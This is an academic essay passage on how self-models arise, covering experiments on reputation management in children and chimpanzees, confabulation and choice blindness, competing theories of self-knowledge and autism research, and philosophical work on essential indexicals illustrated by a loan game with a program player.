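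In one experiment, 96 children, all close to their fifth birthday, each received a sheet to complete with stickers. In the stealing task, the child was one sticker short and could take one from a pile meant for a child who would play later. In the helping task, the child had a spare sticker and could keep it or leave it for the next player, who lacked one. Each child did only one of the tasks, either alone or while an unfamiliar child of about six watched.

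The fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope that moved a platform of food. In one task, pulling the rope took the food away from a low-ranking female, and in the other it brought the food within her reach. The observer was a high-ranking male, so the chimpanzees should have had reason to want his good opinion.

| | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Children: stole | 4% | 24% |
| Children: helped | 28% | 11% |
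| Chimpanzees: stole | 20% | 23% |
| Chimpanzees: helped | 34% | 36% |

The drop in children's stealing was statistically significant, but the rise in helping was only a trend (p = .07, even on a one-sided test). The common summary that five-year-olds "share more and steal less" when watched is therefore secure only for stealing. The chimpanzees behaved almost identically whether or not they were watched.

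The children and chimpanzees did different tasks, so the results don't establish that children have metaperceptions and chimpanzees don't. A child who stole got the sticker she needed, whereas a chimpanzee who "stole" got nothing, because pulling the rope put the food out of everyone's reach. Perhaps chimpanzees would be more careful in front of an audience if they had something to gain. When they competed with a man for banana, most of them took account of what he could see, but he could take the banana away, whereas the high-ranking male could only watch. The experiments suggest that chimpanzees care about being seen when they might lose food as a result, but provide no evidence that they care about being judged.

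Engelmann and colleagues used a young stranger as the observer to rule out fear of adult authority. This doesn't quite rule it out, since a six-year-old from the same day-care centre can tell a teacher. A child who expects that is predicting what the observer will do, and needn't care what the observer thinks of her.

They also chose five-year-olds because children begin to manage second-order reasoning at about that age. But "she thinks I took the sticker" is only a first-order thought. A child needs second-order reasoning for subtler worries, such as whether the observer thinks the child wanted to cheat.

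Some audience effects appear earlier and may not require theory of mind. *Early Reputation Management* found that three-year-olds were more generous after exposure to eyes. If the mere sight of eyes has this effect, children may be responding to a cue without representing anyone's opinion. In *The influence of observers on children’s conformity in moral judgment behavior*, children heard three adults say that kind actions were "not okay", and then rated the actions less favourably themselves. The children conformed more when observers in the room could hear their answers than when they could not. This is harder to explain as a response to a cue, because children reacting only to the presence of observers would have conformed equally in both cases.

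### Managing a reputation on purpose

Holding back in front of an observer takes less skill than planning what the observer will believe. The clearest signs of planning in young children come from experiments in which an adult tells them they have a certain reputation. According to *The Emergence of Lying for Reputational Concerns in 5-Year-Olds*, five-year-olds cheated less in a guessing game if they heard that they had a good reputation to maintain, even when nobody was watching. But children aged three to five who heard that they had a reputation for being smart were more dishonest in a guessing game.

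A general wish to behave well around others would not explain the second result. The children seem to have acted to fit the particular reputation they were given, and winning a guessing game makes a child look smart. This may be real metaperception, in which the child represents what others believe about him and acts to keep them believing it. Or, as Edwardes describes, the child may accept "you are smart" as a fact about himself and try to live up to it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling some children that nobody else would learn the result.

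Five-year-olds also lie about their generosity. *Being honest won't pay* describes an experiment in which children divided stickers between themselves and an anonymous child, and kept most of them. When another child asked how many they had given away, they exaggerated. Yet five-year-olds did not expect someone else to lie in such a situation, an expectation that began to appear in seven-year-olds.

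Children tell these lies about two years before they expect them from others. This is odd, because a child who lied because she understood how reputations work in general should be able to apply that understanding to someone else. Perhaps five-year-olds have only learned that people are pleased to hear about generosity, in which case they could lie successfully with very little theory of mind. Or perhaps predicting a lie is harder than telling one because children have to imagine a stranger's motives, whereas they already feel their own.

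By about eight, children's behaviour is more plainly strategic. They are more generous when a third party is watching and when their generosity could affect whether others choose them for a later game. Around this age they also begin to talk about their reputations in interviews. *No good deed goes unpunished* describes a further problem that older children and adults face. A generous act can harm a person's reputation if others think he did it to impress them. To avoid this, he has to predict what they will believe about his motives as well as his actions.

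### Do adults see themselves in the looking glass?

If people build their self-models out of others' opinions, adults should know those opinions fairly well. In 1979 Sidney Shrauger and Thomas Schoeneman reviewed more than fifty relevant studies. People's views of themselves agreed well with how they thought others saw them, but not consistently with how others actually saw them. There was also no clear sign that everyday feedback changed people's self-views.

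Kenny and DePaulo's later analysis, in which people's guesses about how others saw them mostly followed their self-ratings, suggests why. Someone who considers herself funny assumes that her colleagues do too. The agreement between her self-view and her metaperceptions is then no evidence that the metaperceptions came first, because she may have based them on her self-view.

One reply is that Cooley wrote about imagined judgements and did not claim they were accurate. The boy with the new haircut will be ashamed whether or not his classmate is laughing. This defends the looking-glass self, but it weakens the argument that predicting others' views gives an agent a reason to model itself. That argument assumes the predictions are useful, and an agent that projects its picture of itself onto everyone else will make useful predictions only where others happen to share that picture.

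Mead's version fits the data better. The people in Kenny and DePaulo's studies knew much more about how others saw them in general than about how one person's view differed from the rest. Someone who has learned to see herself through a generalised other should show this pattern, because she uses one combined view of herself to predict how each new acquaintance sees her. But someone who has learned what she is like by watching her own behaviour should show it too, provided that other people have been watching the same behaviour.

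Other people may also hide their opinions. Adults rarely tell a colleague that he is boring, so he has little to correct his guesses with. Parents and classmates are less tactful, and a child hears far more descriptions of herself than an adult does. If a self-model forms mainly in childhood, an adult could use it to guess what everyone thinks of her, even though it came from other people. Studies of adults who have just met would then show how people use a finished self-model, but very little about how they acquired it. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Supporting the theory would require studies that follow children for years and show that parents' opinions predict later changes in how the children see themselves, after allowing for what the children are actually like.

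There is better evidence that an audience can change an adult's self-model. In 1992 the psychologist Dianne Tice asked students to present themselves as having a particular trait, such as being outgoing. Students who did this in front of someone later described themselves as having more of the trait than students who did it privately. However, they did not need any idea of what the observer thought of them. Knowing that someone had seen the performance may have been enough to make them take it more seriously as a fact about themselves.

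## People who misreport their own reasons: is self-knowledge mindreading turned inward?

Adults often explain their own behaviour confidently and wrongly. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings, laid out in a row, and picked the pair they thought best. Forty per cent chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and almost all denied that position had affected them.

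Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation. The stocking study could show confabulation only across the whole group, because any single shopper might have picked the same pair for some other reason. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) say that Nisbett and Wilson's article is perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but that nobody had built a research programme on it. They wanted a method that could detect confabulation in individuals.

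### Reasons for choices people never made

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to secretly hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

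Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 switches when they happened. A generous count, which included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something, put the total at no more than 26%. Participants were no better at noticing a switch when the two faces looked very different. Unlimited time to choose helped a little.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some could not have been true. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman said he had chosen the woman in the switched photograph for her dark hair. A few people instead praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were now holding, so people sometimes still gave part of their original reason.

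The participants had little at stake and no reason to be suspicious, and Johansson and colleagues expect that most would have spotted the switches if their task had been to look for them. Some may have honestly described what they liked about the photograph in front of them, without noticing that they had been asked a different question. Of those who missed every switch, 84% believed that they would have noticed one. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, similarly found that people who thought they were good at monitoring their own thinking tended to be worse at judging when their answers were right.

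Split-brain patients provide more dramatic examples. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains. Each half then sees only one side of a scene, and usually only the left half can speak. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient's left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snowy scene, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

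This evidence shows that someone can interpret his own behaviour as an onlooker would and feel that he is simply reporting his reasons. It comes from very few patients, too few to estimate how often this happens. It also cannot show that healthy people explain themselves in the same way, because the half of the brain that was speaking had never seen the snow.

### Pointing mindreading at oneself

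The philosopher Peter Carruthers (2011) argues in *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of the thoughts of others* that a single mindreading faculty supplies all our knowledge of beliefs, desires, decisions and other propositional attitudes, whether they are our own or someone else's.

People have more evidence when they apply the mindreading faculty to themselves than when they apply it to others. Carruthers accepts that a woman has direct access to her inner speech, her mental images and the feeling of her heart racing. But inner speech is only evidence of what she thinks. If the words "I must ring my sister" run through her head while she keeps putting off the call, she still has to work out whether she wants to ring. She usually does this too quickly to notice that she is interpreting anything.

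Carruthers can therefore explain choice blindness easily. The participant sees himself holding a photograph, believes that he chose it, and works out what someone like him would like about it. An onlooker who trusted the experimenter would make the same mistake.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik reached a similar view by studying children. In 1988 she and Janet Astington showed young children a sweet box, let them discover that it held pencils, and asked what they had thought was in it before they opened it. Many three-year-olds said "pencils", and they tended to say that another child who had not looked inside would think so too. If children could observe their own beliefs directly, they should have done better on the question about themselves. Gopnik and Andrew Meltzoff concluded that people know themselves through a theory, as they know others, and that the impression of seeing one's own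 mind directly "is an illusion" (quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on self-consciousness).

This view gives the social argument a simple way to explain self-models. A job candidate has good reason to become skilled at modelling interviewers, colleagues and rivals. If the same skill works on her own behaviour, she needs little extra machinery to model herself. This holds even if the people she first practised on had no opinion of her. Carruthers thinks that mindreading evolved for dealing with others and that self-awareness came from turning it inwards, whereas Humphrey thought that people understand others by first looking into themselves.

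Other people also give the candidate a reason to turn mindreading inwards, because they ask her to explain herself. Frith (2012) argues in *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* that reflecting on our own thinking lets us justify our behaviour to others, although we have very limited access to the processes that produced it. When an interviewer asks the candidate why she left her last job, she has to come up with a theory of herself on the spot.

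But a theory that a person makes up on the spot about her own reasons may not last. The participant who praised dark hair may have soon forgotten his explanation. If so, he used mindreading on himself without adding to an integrated self-model. Johansson and colleagues mention further experiments in which switched choices changed people's later preferences, so at least some of these mistakes have lasting effects.

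### Starting from oneself

The philosopher Alvin Goldman defends the opposite order. On his simulation theory, a man predicts what his neighbour will do by imagining himself in her situation, with her beliefs and desires, using his own decision-making process to choose an action, and attributing that choice to her. To do this, he must already be able to recognise his own mental states.

Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich propose that humans have a monitoring mechanism separate from the abilities used to understand other people. It takes a belief, such as "the train is late", and produces the belief "I believe that the train is late." The mechanism needs no theory of how minds work. It also doesn't detect why a person holds a belief, so Nichols and Stich can accept that people confabulate about their reasons. In their view, people have to theorise about the causes of their own behaviour, just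 as they do about the causes of anyone else's.

The three accounts make different predictions about a person who is bad at reading other minds.

| | How people know their own beliefs and desires | If mindreading is impaired |
|---|---|---|
| Carruthers | They interpret themselves with the faculty that reads others | Self-knowledge should suffer too |
| Goldman | They recognise them directly, then project them onto others | Self-knowledge can survive if the problem lies in imagining other people's situations |
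| Nichols and Stich | A separate mechanism detects them | Self-knowledge should survive unless something has also damaged that mechanism |

### What autism was supposed to settle

Autistic people often find mindreading difficult, so both sides looked to autism for evidence. Goldman, Nichols and Stich all expected autistic people's self-knowledge to be intact, and an early study seemed to support them. In 1994 Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave three men with Asperger's syndrome a device that beeped at random, and asked what was in their minds at each beep. The men could answer, but they mostly described visual images, which Carruthers thinks people can access without mindreading.

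Later researchers turned to metacognition, which means monitoring or judging one's own mental states. In *Linking Metacognition and Mindreading* (2020), Nicholson, Williams, Carruthers and colleagues tested 25 autistic children and adolescents and 25 non-autistic participants of similar age and IQ. On each trial, participants chose the lighter or more densely dotted of two patches. In one version, they then bet on their choice by clicking one of two shapes, which stood for high and low stakes. In the other, they answered "Are you confident?", with the same points at stake.

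The team then ran the tasks with students. Some did only these tasks, while others also listened to short phrases and judged what the speaker was thinking or feeling. Other groups instead judged whether the speaker was male or female, either from the same phrases or from flatly spoken sentences with the words in reverse order. The table shows how well bets or answers about confidence separated right choices from wrong ones; higher numbers mean better separation.

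| | Betting on shapes | Saying whether they were confident |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic children and adolescents | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Non-autistic children and adolescents | 1.03 | 1.36 |
| Students, no second task | 1.38 | 1.76 |
| Students judging speakers' thoughts and feelings | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Students judging speakers' sex, normal phrases | – | 1.14 |
| Students judging speakers' sex, reversed sentences | – | 1.43 |

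People who were poor at mindreading, or busy with a mindreading task, were worse at judging their confidence but differed little in their betting. This is what Carruthers would expect if saying "I'm confident" takes mindreading and betting doesn't. A person may bet high because an easy choice feels good, without thinking about how sure she is. Nicholson and colleagues point out that monkeys could bet successfully in the same way. Some researchers had taken monkeys' bets as evidence that they know their own minds despite a poor grasp of others', which would favour a self-first account.

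The results are less decisive than the pattern suggests. The evidence that the difference between the autistic and non-autistic groups depended on the task was only borderline significant (p = .05), and every child did the betting task first, so tiredness could have affected the confidence task more. Among the students, raw scores were almost the same whether they judged a speaker's sex from normal phrases or judged feelings. A gap appeared after adjusting for how well people could tell the patches apart, but the adjusted results favoured a real difference by odds of only 1.4 to 1. The comparison with reversed sentences was clearer, at nearly 4 to 1. Nicholson and colleagues also concede that choosing between new emotion words each time may demand more attention than repeatedly choosing between "male" and "female".

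Studies of autistic adults often find no deficit in judging their own accuracy. *Putting Your Money Where Your Mouth is* (Carpenter, Williams and Nicholson, 2019) found that students and members of the public with more autistic traits judged their own accuracy less well, but adults with an autism diagnosis did as well as a comparison group, though they took longer. *A meta-analysis and critical review of metacognitive accuracy in autism* (Carpenter and Williams, 2022) found a moderate reduction in autistic children and almost none in adults, according to a summary in *Metacognition and Cognitive Flexibility in Autistic and Neurotypically‐Developing Populations* (Ordin, Barbarroja and colleagues, 2025).

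Ordin and colleagues themselves found a difference in the other direction. They asked 33 autistic people aged 16 to 35, and 33 others, to rotate three-dimensional shapes in their minds. The autistic participants made more mistakes but were better at telling when they were making them.

A 2026 study, *Dissociation between implicit and explicit gaze perception and their metacognitive representations*, seems to favour Carruthers again, though its evidence may be weak. People with more autistic traits were worse at judging their accuracy on an explicit test of gaze perception (r = −.34) but not on an implicit one. The average scores for these judgements were 0.44 for people with more traits and 0.54 for those with fewer, and 0.5 normally means that confidence carries no information about accuracy. If hardly anyone's confidence tracked their accuracy, the correlation is little help in explaining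 what makes self-knowledge good.

The type of judgement also seems to matter. *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees* reviews studies in which autistic adults predicted their own learning normally but had more trouble telling what they had seen from what they had imagined. A general deficit in self-knowledge would have impaired both.

### Children's timing and brain scans

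Gopnik's results have held up. In 2001 Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson combined 178 studies of false belief and found that children did about equally well on questions about themselves and about others. But Gopnik asked about a belief that the child had just given up, so a child with perfect access to her present beliefs could still answer wrongly because she had forgotten the old one.

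Nichols and Stich prefer studies with questions about the present. In a 1988 experiment by Heinz Wimmer and colleagues, young children could often say whether they knew what was in a box, but were much worse at saying whether another child knew. This may not show that self-knowledge develops first, because a child can answer "Do you know what's in the box?" without representing herself as knowing anything. She can check whether an answer comes to mind and say yes if one does.

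Studies of babies also do not settle whether understanding one's own mind or understanding other minds comes first. Some experiments suggest that babies in their second year anticipate what someone with a false belief will do, though other laboratories have struggled to repeat several of these results. Babies of a similar age also ask for help when they have forgotten where a toy is. If both abilities have simple early forms, which comes first depends on how strictly a researcher defines mindreading and metacognition.

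Brain scans slightly favour a shared system. *The difference between metacognition and mindreading* argues that the two abilities have the same structure and differ mainly in whose mental states a person monitors. In 2018 Anthony Vaccaro and Stephen Fleming pooled 47 imaging studies of metacognition and found an overlap with mindreading in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Goldman would also expect an overlap, since he thinks mindreading uses self-knowledge. Even Nichols and Stich could accept one, because a region visible in a scan contains many millions of neurons, enough for two separate mechanisms.

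### What each view can explain away

Carruthers can explain autistic adults' good scores by saying they have learned to read minds well enough, or have worked out rules such as "if I hesitated, I'm probably wrong". The slower responses that Carpenter and colleagues recorded fit this explanation. But if normal scores are compatible with his theory, low scores in children support it less than they first appear to. He would have more trouble with the rotation result if the same people were also poor mindreaders. He could not explain someone who had lost mindreading entirely but still reported her decisions accurately when her behaviour, inner speech and images gave no clue to them.

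Goldman can accept that autistic children have poor self-knowledge and argue that they may have trouble understanding other minds because they have trouble recognising their own states. Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule this out. Goldman can also explain why mindreading interferes with judging one's own confidence, since he thinks both use the ability to recognise one's own states. He would have more difficulty explaining a person who reads others fluently but cannot tell what she herself believes or wants.

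Nichols and Stich could say that autism happens to affect both of their systems. That doesn't explain why a mindreading task would disrupt ordinary students' judgements of confidence, so they would have to attribute the disruption to the task's general difficulty. They could no longer do so if several laboratories found the same interference when comparing the mindreading task with an equally hard one.

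None of the existing evidence is as clear as these cases. The argument from confabulation is also narrower than Carruthers needs, because all three accounts allow people to be wrong about why they did something. The accounts differ on whether people can detect what they currently believe or want.

### Learning to say how sure you are

Heyes, Bang and colleagues (2020), in *Knowing Ourselves Together*, suggest another social origin for part of self-knowledge. They argue that people learn explicit metacognition, the conscious kind they can put into words, largely from others. It helps individuals and also lets people combine what they know. If two friends disagree about which turning to take, they will do better to follow whichever of them has good reason to be sure. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, had already proposed that humans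 have a kind of metacognition for sharing such information, separate from an older kind that controls their own thinking.

Heyes and colleagues divide what a child has to learn into three parts:

- She has to tell feelings apart, such as fear and uncertainty. Adults help by naming them, as when a coach tells a nervous athlete that she is excited rather than unprepared.
- She has to learn what the feelings mean. People usually take an easily read statement to be true, but after an experimenter shows them easy statements that are false and difficult ones that are true, they begin to treat ease as a sign of falsehood.
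- She has to express them in a way that others understand. If "sure" means 85% to her and 75% to her friend, they will weigh each other's opinions badly. Groups in laboratories quickly settle on shared meanings, and those that coordinate better make more accurate decisions.

There is good evidence that training improves people's ability to judge their own memory. In one experiment, feedback on people's confidence in a perceptual task also improved their confidence judgements in a memory task. In another, people randomly assigned to mindfulness training became better at judging their own memories than people who received advice about nutrition. But this doesn't show that the ability comes from teaching, because training can also improve children's running, which is not a cultural invention.

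Differences between cultures would be more informative, but the known ones concern only how confident people are. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Heyes and colleagues knew of no comparable research on how accurate people's confidence is. They also had no direct evidence on whether cultural learning builds a new system for self-evaluation or, as Carruthers might prefer, supplies new inputs to a system already used for mindreading. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* also links explicit metacognition to mindreading and the demands of conversation, but leaves open how much of it is genetic and how much is cultural.

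On this proposal, the job candidate needs to represent herself because she has to tell others how far they can rely on her judgement, and she could do that without predicting what they think of her. She can use the resulting self-model to judge when she is likely to be mistaken about the turning, but not whether she is ambitious, careless or kind.

Heyes and colleagues suggest a way to test whether people pass on metacognitive skill. If they do, someone who works with a partner whose confidence closely tracks their accuracy should become better at judging her own confidence than someone with a less discerning partner. An experimenter could then test her alone on a different kind of task, where copying her partner's way of sounding sure would not help.

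## The shopper who did not know the mess was his: must a self-model be first-personal?

People who explain choices they never made are wrong about their reasons, but they know that the reasons they are trying to explain are their own. The philosopher John Perry describes the opposite problem in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). He once followed a trail of sugar across a supermarket floor, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He pushed his cart up one side of a tall counter and down the other, and the trail grew thicker with each lap. Finally he realised that the torn sack was in his own cart.

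Perry had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. This was a true belief about himself, but it only kept him walking. He stopped when he came to believe something that he would express as "I am making a mess".

An indexical is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry calls this "I" essential because no other term for him explains why he stopped. Believing "John Perry is making a mess" would explain it only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A description doesn't work either, because he might have thought of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway store west of the Mississippi, forgetting that he had shaved and gone to the A&P. His belief about the bearded philosopher would then have been false, even though "I am making a mess" was still true.

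Seeing himself would not have been enough either. Perry imagines mirrors at the ends of the aisle, in which he sees a man with a leaking sack. He points and says, truly, "He is making a mess." But he would then speed up to catch the man, because he doesn't realize he is looking at himself.

Perry's solution is to separate what people believe from the state they are in when they believe it. All shoppers who think "I am making a mess" are in the same kind of state, which leads them to check their own carts. But they don't believe the same thing, because each belief is about a different person.

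He credits many of these points to Hector-Neri Castañeda, who had studied how people report such beliefs. David Lewis's *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979) discusses one of Castañeda's examples, "The editor of *Soul* knows that he is a millionaire." This normally means that the editor knows that he himself is a millionaire. If he had forgotten that he was the editor, he could read that the editor of *Soul* was a millionaire without realizing that he was one himself. Castañeda argued that nothing else can replace "he himself" in such a report. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Oedipus, who knew that the killer of Laius would meet a terrible fate long before he knew that he himself would.

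### Two gods who know everything except which god they are

Lewis argued that some knowledge about oneself is not knowledge of a fact about the world. He imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which of the two he is.

One might reply that the gods have missed a fact, because there may be another possible world exactly like theirs except that the gods have swapped places, and they don't know which of the two worlds is real. Lewis answers that they could know that too. A god who is certain that he lives in the unswapped world could still not know which of its two mountains he lives on.

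The gods must have unusual minds to be this ignorant. A god who felt his arm move as the manna fell would know which one he was. Lewis suggests that they might see every part of their world equally well, and so be unable to tell where they are looking from.

Lewis proposes that to believe something is to ascribe a property to oneself. On the view he rejects, it is to accept a proposition, which he defines as a set of possible worlds. Someone who believes that it is raining in Paris would then think that the real world is one of those in which it is raining there. On Lewis's view, he ascribes to himself the property of living in such a world. Everyone in a world shares that property if anyone there has it, but only some inhabitants may have a property like living on the tallest mountain. A god can learn which god he is only by ascribing to himself a property of this second kind.

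Lewis's claim that every belief is a self-ascription does not imply that every creature with beliefs has a first-person self-model. On his account, a man who believes that it is raining in Paris ascribes to himself the property of living in a world where it is raining in Paris, but in doing so he learns nothing about his own traits or likely behaviour.

### A player with a perfect table

Lewis compares knowledge of the world to a map without a dot marking its own location. The map is accurate, but a lost traveller can't work out where she is from the map alone. Metaperceptions can be incomplete in the same way.

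Suppose four players can ask one another for loans. A loan is worth 10 coins to the borrower, each request costs 4 coins, and players lend only to those they consider reliable. One player is a program with a correct table of what everyone believes.

| | About Player 1 | About Player 2 | About Player 3 | About Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 believes | – | unreliable | reliable | unreliable |
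| Player 2 believes | unreliable | – | unreliable | reliable |
| Player 3 believes | unreliable | reliable | – | unreliable |
| Player 4 believes | reliable | unreliable | unreliable | – |

The program can predict how the other players will treat it without knowing that it is Player 3. It can predict that Player 1 will lend to Player 3 and refuse Players 2 and 4. It can also work out that Player 3 should ask Player 1 and will gain 6 coins by doing so. With a second table of what the players believe about one another's beliefs, it could make second-order predictions too.

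But the program cannot use these predictions to decide whom to ask. Its expected gain from a request *a* is

EU(a) = Σ_i P(I am Player i) · u(i, a),

where u(i, a) is what Player *i* would gain by making that request. The program can work out every u(i, a) from the table, but none of the probabilities. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to be any of the four. Whichever player it asks, there is only a one-in-four chance that it is the player whom that lender trusts. (If it asks itself, it simply wastes the fee.) Its expected gain is 0.25 × 10 − 4 = −1.5 coins, so it should ask nobody. If it learns "I am Player 3", it can ask Player 1 and gain 6 coins.

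The program needs this extra fact because the best lender to ask is different for each player. If Player 4 lent to everyone, the program could ask Player 4 without this fact and gain 3.5 coins on average.

The program might be able to discover which player it is. Perry (2023), in *On Knowing Who I Am*, mentions Wittgenstein's suggestion that someone who doubts which person in a room he is could raise an arm and see whose arm goes up. The program could likewise make an unusual request and look in the game's records for the player who made it. Or it could compare its own opinions of the other players with the rows of the table. Both methods start from something the program already treats as its own, either a move or an opinion, and no further information about Players 1 to 4 could replace that starting point.

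### Can François duck without thinking "I"?

The program could also win its 6 coins without ever finding out who it is. Suppose that it works out the best request for every player and submits all four:

- Player 1 asks Player 4.
- Player 2 asks Player 3.
- Player 3 asks Player 1.
- Player 4 asks Player 2.

The game server accepts a request only from the account of the player named in it. It carries out the request from Player 3 and rejects the other three without charging for them.

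Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose a model of action that works in much the same way. Their example in *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet. The usual explanation is that he believes "I am about to be shot" and wants not to be. Cappelen and Dever think it is enough that he believes François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes François will be safe if François ducks.

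In their Action Inventory Model, an agent forms many impersonal intentions of this kind but acts only on the ones that match something he can do. Cappelen and Dever are attacking the claim that action *requires* first-person thoughts, so they need only one possible agent that acts without them, and they do not claim that people really work like this. In another of their examples, assistants monitor a chief executive's brain and bring him whatever he wants, so he never has to know where anything is in relation to himself.

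The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* describes several replies. In one, José Luis Bermúdez argues that François could have all these beliefs and desires and still not duck, because he might believe that he was not François. They therefore can't fully explain why he ducks. But many things can stop a person from acting, including paralysis and weakness of will. If an explanation had to rule out all of them, no explanation in terms of beliefs and desires would be complete.

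Dilip Ninan and Stephan Torre offer a stronger reply. Suppose Anaïs shares François's beliefs about the danger and wants him not to be shot. He ducks, while she runs for help. Cappelen and Dever can say that only François is able to perform the action "François ducks". Ninan objects that both of them are able to duck, so the model doesn't explain why only François does. Torre adds that Anaïs might have a magical power to make François duck and fail to use it because she doesn't know she has it, so being able to do something is not enough to explain doing it.

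The loan game shows why Ninan's point matters. The program's trick works only because each request names the player making it, which lets the server reject the wrong ones. If the only commands were "ask Player 1", "ask Player 2" and so on, the server would carry out all four, and the program would pay 16 coins in fees for a loan worth 10. The program avoids Torre's objection by trying everything, but that would be a bad policy for someone under fire.

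Cappelen and Dever seem right that action does not always require a first-person thought. But in each of their examples, something else connects beliefs about an agent to that agent's behaviour. The server does this for the program, and the assistants do it for the chief executive.

### Acting for oneself without representing oneself

In animals, the body can make this connection. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, says that many critics misunderstood him. He had claimed that indexicals are essential to certain explanations, not that thinking or acting requires an inner word for "I". When a waiter puts a beer in front of him, he sees it, reaches out and drinks. Anyone sitting in front of a beer could make the same movements, and each person would drink his own. A chicken that sees a grain of corn and pecks at it likewise feeds itself without having to represent which chicken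 it is, because its eyes guide only its own beak.

Ruth Millikan criticised the link between indexicals and action in *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990). She denied that agents generally need to take account of how an indexical relates to what it refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan thinks a person can have an inner name for the individual whose behaviour they know how to control directly. This know-how makes it that person's name for themselves. The name need not work like the word "I", whose reference changes with the speaker.

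Kristina Musholt defends a related view of experience in *Nonconceptual Self-Consciousness?*, that creatures can be aware of themselves without representing themselves. One of her reasons is that if experience represented the self, it is hard to see why it could not also misrepresent the self.

But wiring of this kind helps only with some information. Perry adapts another of Castañeda's examples, about a war hero with amnesia whom Perry calls Elwood Fritchey. When a nurse brings food, Elwood knows that he is hungry and whose mouth to put the food in. But when he reads in a list of missing soldiers that Elwood Fritchey was born in Broken Bow, Nebraska, he doesn't realise that he himself was born there.

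Perry's explanation depends on the difference between feeling that your legs are crossed and seeing that they are. Elwood normally learns only about himself from hunger, but he can learn about anybody from a list. Ratings and gossip, like the list, can be about anybody, so an agent could be very good at feeding itself and still fail to recognise its own reputation.

### Knowing that someone is aware of you

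Someone face to face with another person may not need a name or description. If a stranger on a train glares at a woman, she usually doesn't have to work out whom he is glaring at.

Christopher Peacocke uses the term "interpersonal self-consciousness" for the awareness that one features, oneself, in another person's consciousness as a conscious subject, which requires more than being seen. Léa Salje (2017), in *Thinking About You*, illustrates the difference with the final scene of *The Winter's Tale*, in which Leontes looks at his wife Hermione, believes she is a statue, and remarks on her wrinkles. She knows that he is looking at her and that he does not think she can hear him. Salje then imagines Hermione winking at him, so that each is aware of the other and of the other's awareness.

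Peacocke's definition of interpersonal self-consciousness presupposes the first person, because "oneself" in it plays the same role as Castañeda's "he himself". According to a review of *The Mirror of the World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks that some simple creatures perceive food without representing themselves, while others represent themselves without being able to think "I". He reserves the more advanced forms of self-consciousness for creatures whose abilities go beyond first-person thought. Salje reports that Peacocke explains conversations between "I" and "you" using only first-person and third-person concepts, and concepts of those concepts.

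Salje objects that this could require very complicated thoughts. If I tell a friend "you look nice", I might have to think of her as the person I am conscious of as being conscious of me being conscious of her. Yet children typically use "you" by the age of three. Salje proposes that "you" expresses a simple concept of its own. Two people must be aware of each other to use it, but they needn't represent all the layers of that awareness. If she is right, a child can take part in such an exchange without much recursive theory of mind. Her proposal doesn't show that the exchange creates the child's first-person thought, and she leaves the relation between "I" and "you" for another occasion.

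The philosopher Lucy O'Brien's account of feeling self-conscious also starts from the first person. On her account, a man who feels self-conscious is aware of someone as seen from the outside, aware that he himself is that person, and aware that others may judge that person. Player 3 lacks the second awareness. But James Laing, in *Ordinary Self-Consciousness as Philosophical Problem*, argues that people under someone's gaze attend to the person looking at them and to the problem of how to respond, and are not preoccupied with an outside view of themselves. This seems true of the woman on the train, and it suggests that she can feel the stranger's attention as directed at her without first picturing someone and identifying that person as herself.

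Stephen Langfur goes further in *Cogitor ergo sum*, arguing that a child first becomes aware of himself through another person's attention. When a mother looks at and talks to her baby at two or three months, he perceives her and also has an impression of something she is addressing. That something is the self as he first encounters it. Once he learns to speak, he can talk to himself as she did and no longer needs her to do it.

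Zahavi's objection to Cooley and Mead applies here too. The baby could not know that he is the target unless he already had some awareness of himself, if only a simple model of his own body.

Musholt takes a position between Peacocke's and Langfur's in her post *Self and Others*. She thinks children develop explicit thoughts about themselves in parallel with their understanding of other people as subjects. A child who discovers that his sister wants the window open while he wants it shut has a reason to represent whose wish is whose. This is the most plausible of the three accounts, because the child's body can determine which wishes move his arms, while other people give him a reason to think of those wishes as "mine".

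### When a fixed pointer is enough

An agent can predict what others believe about it without any first-person representation. The program in the loan game made all its predictions without one. The social argument for self-models therefore has to rely on what an agent does with its predictions.

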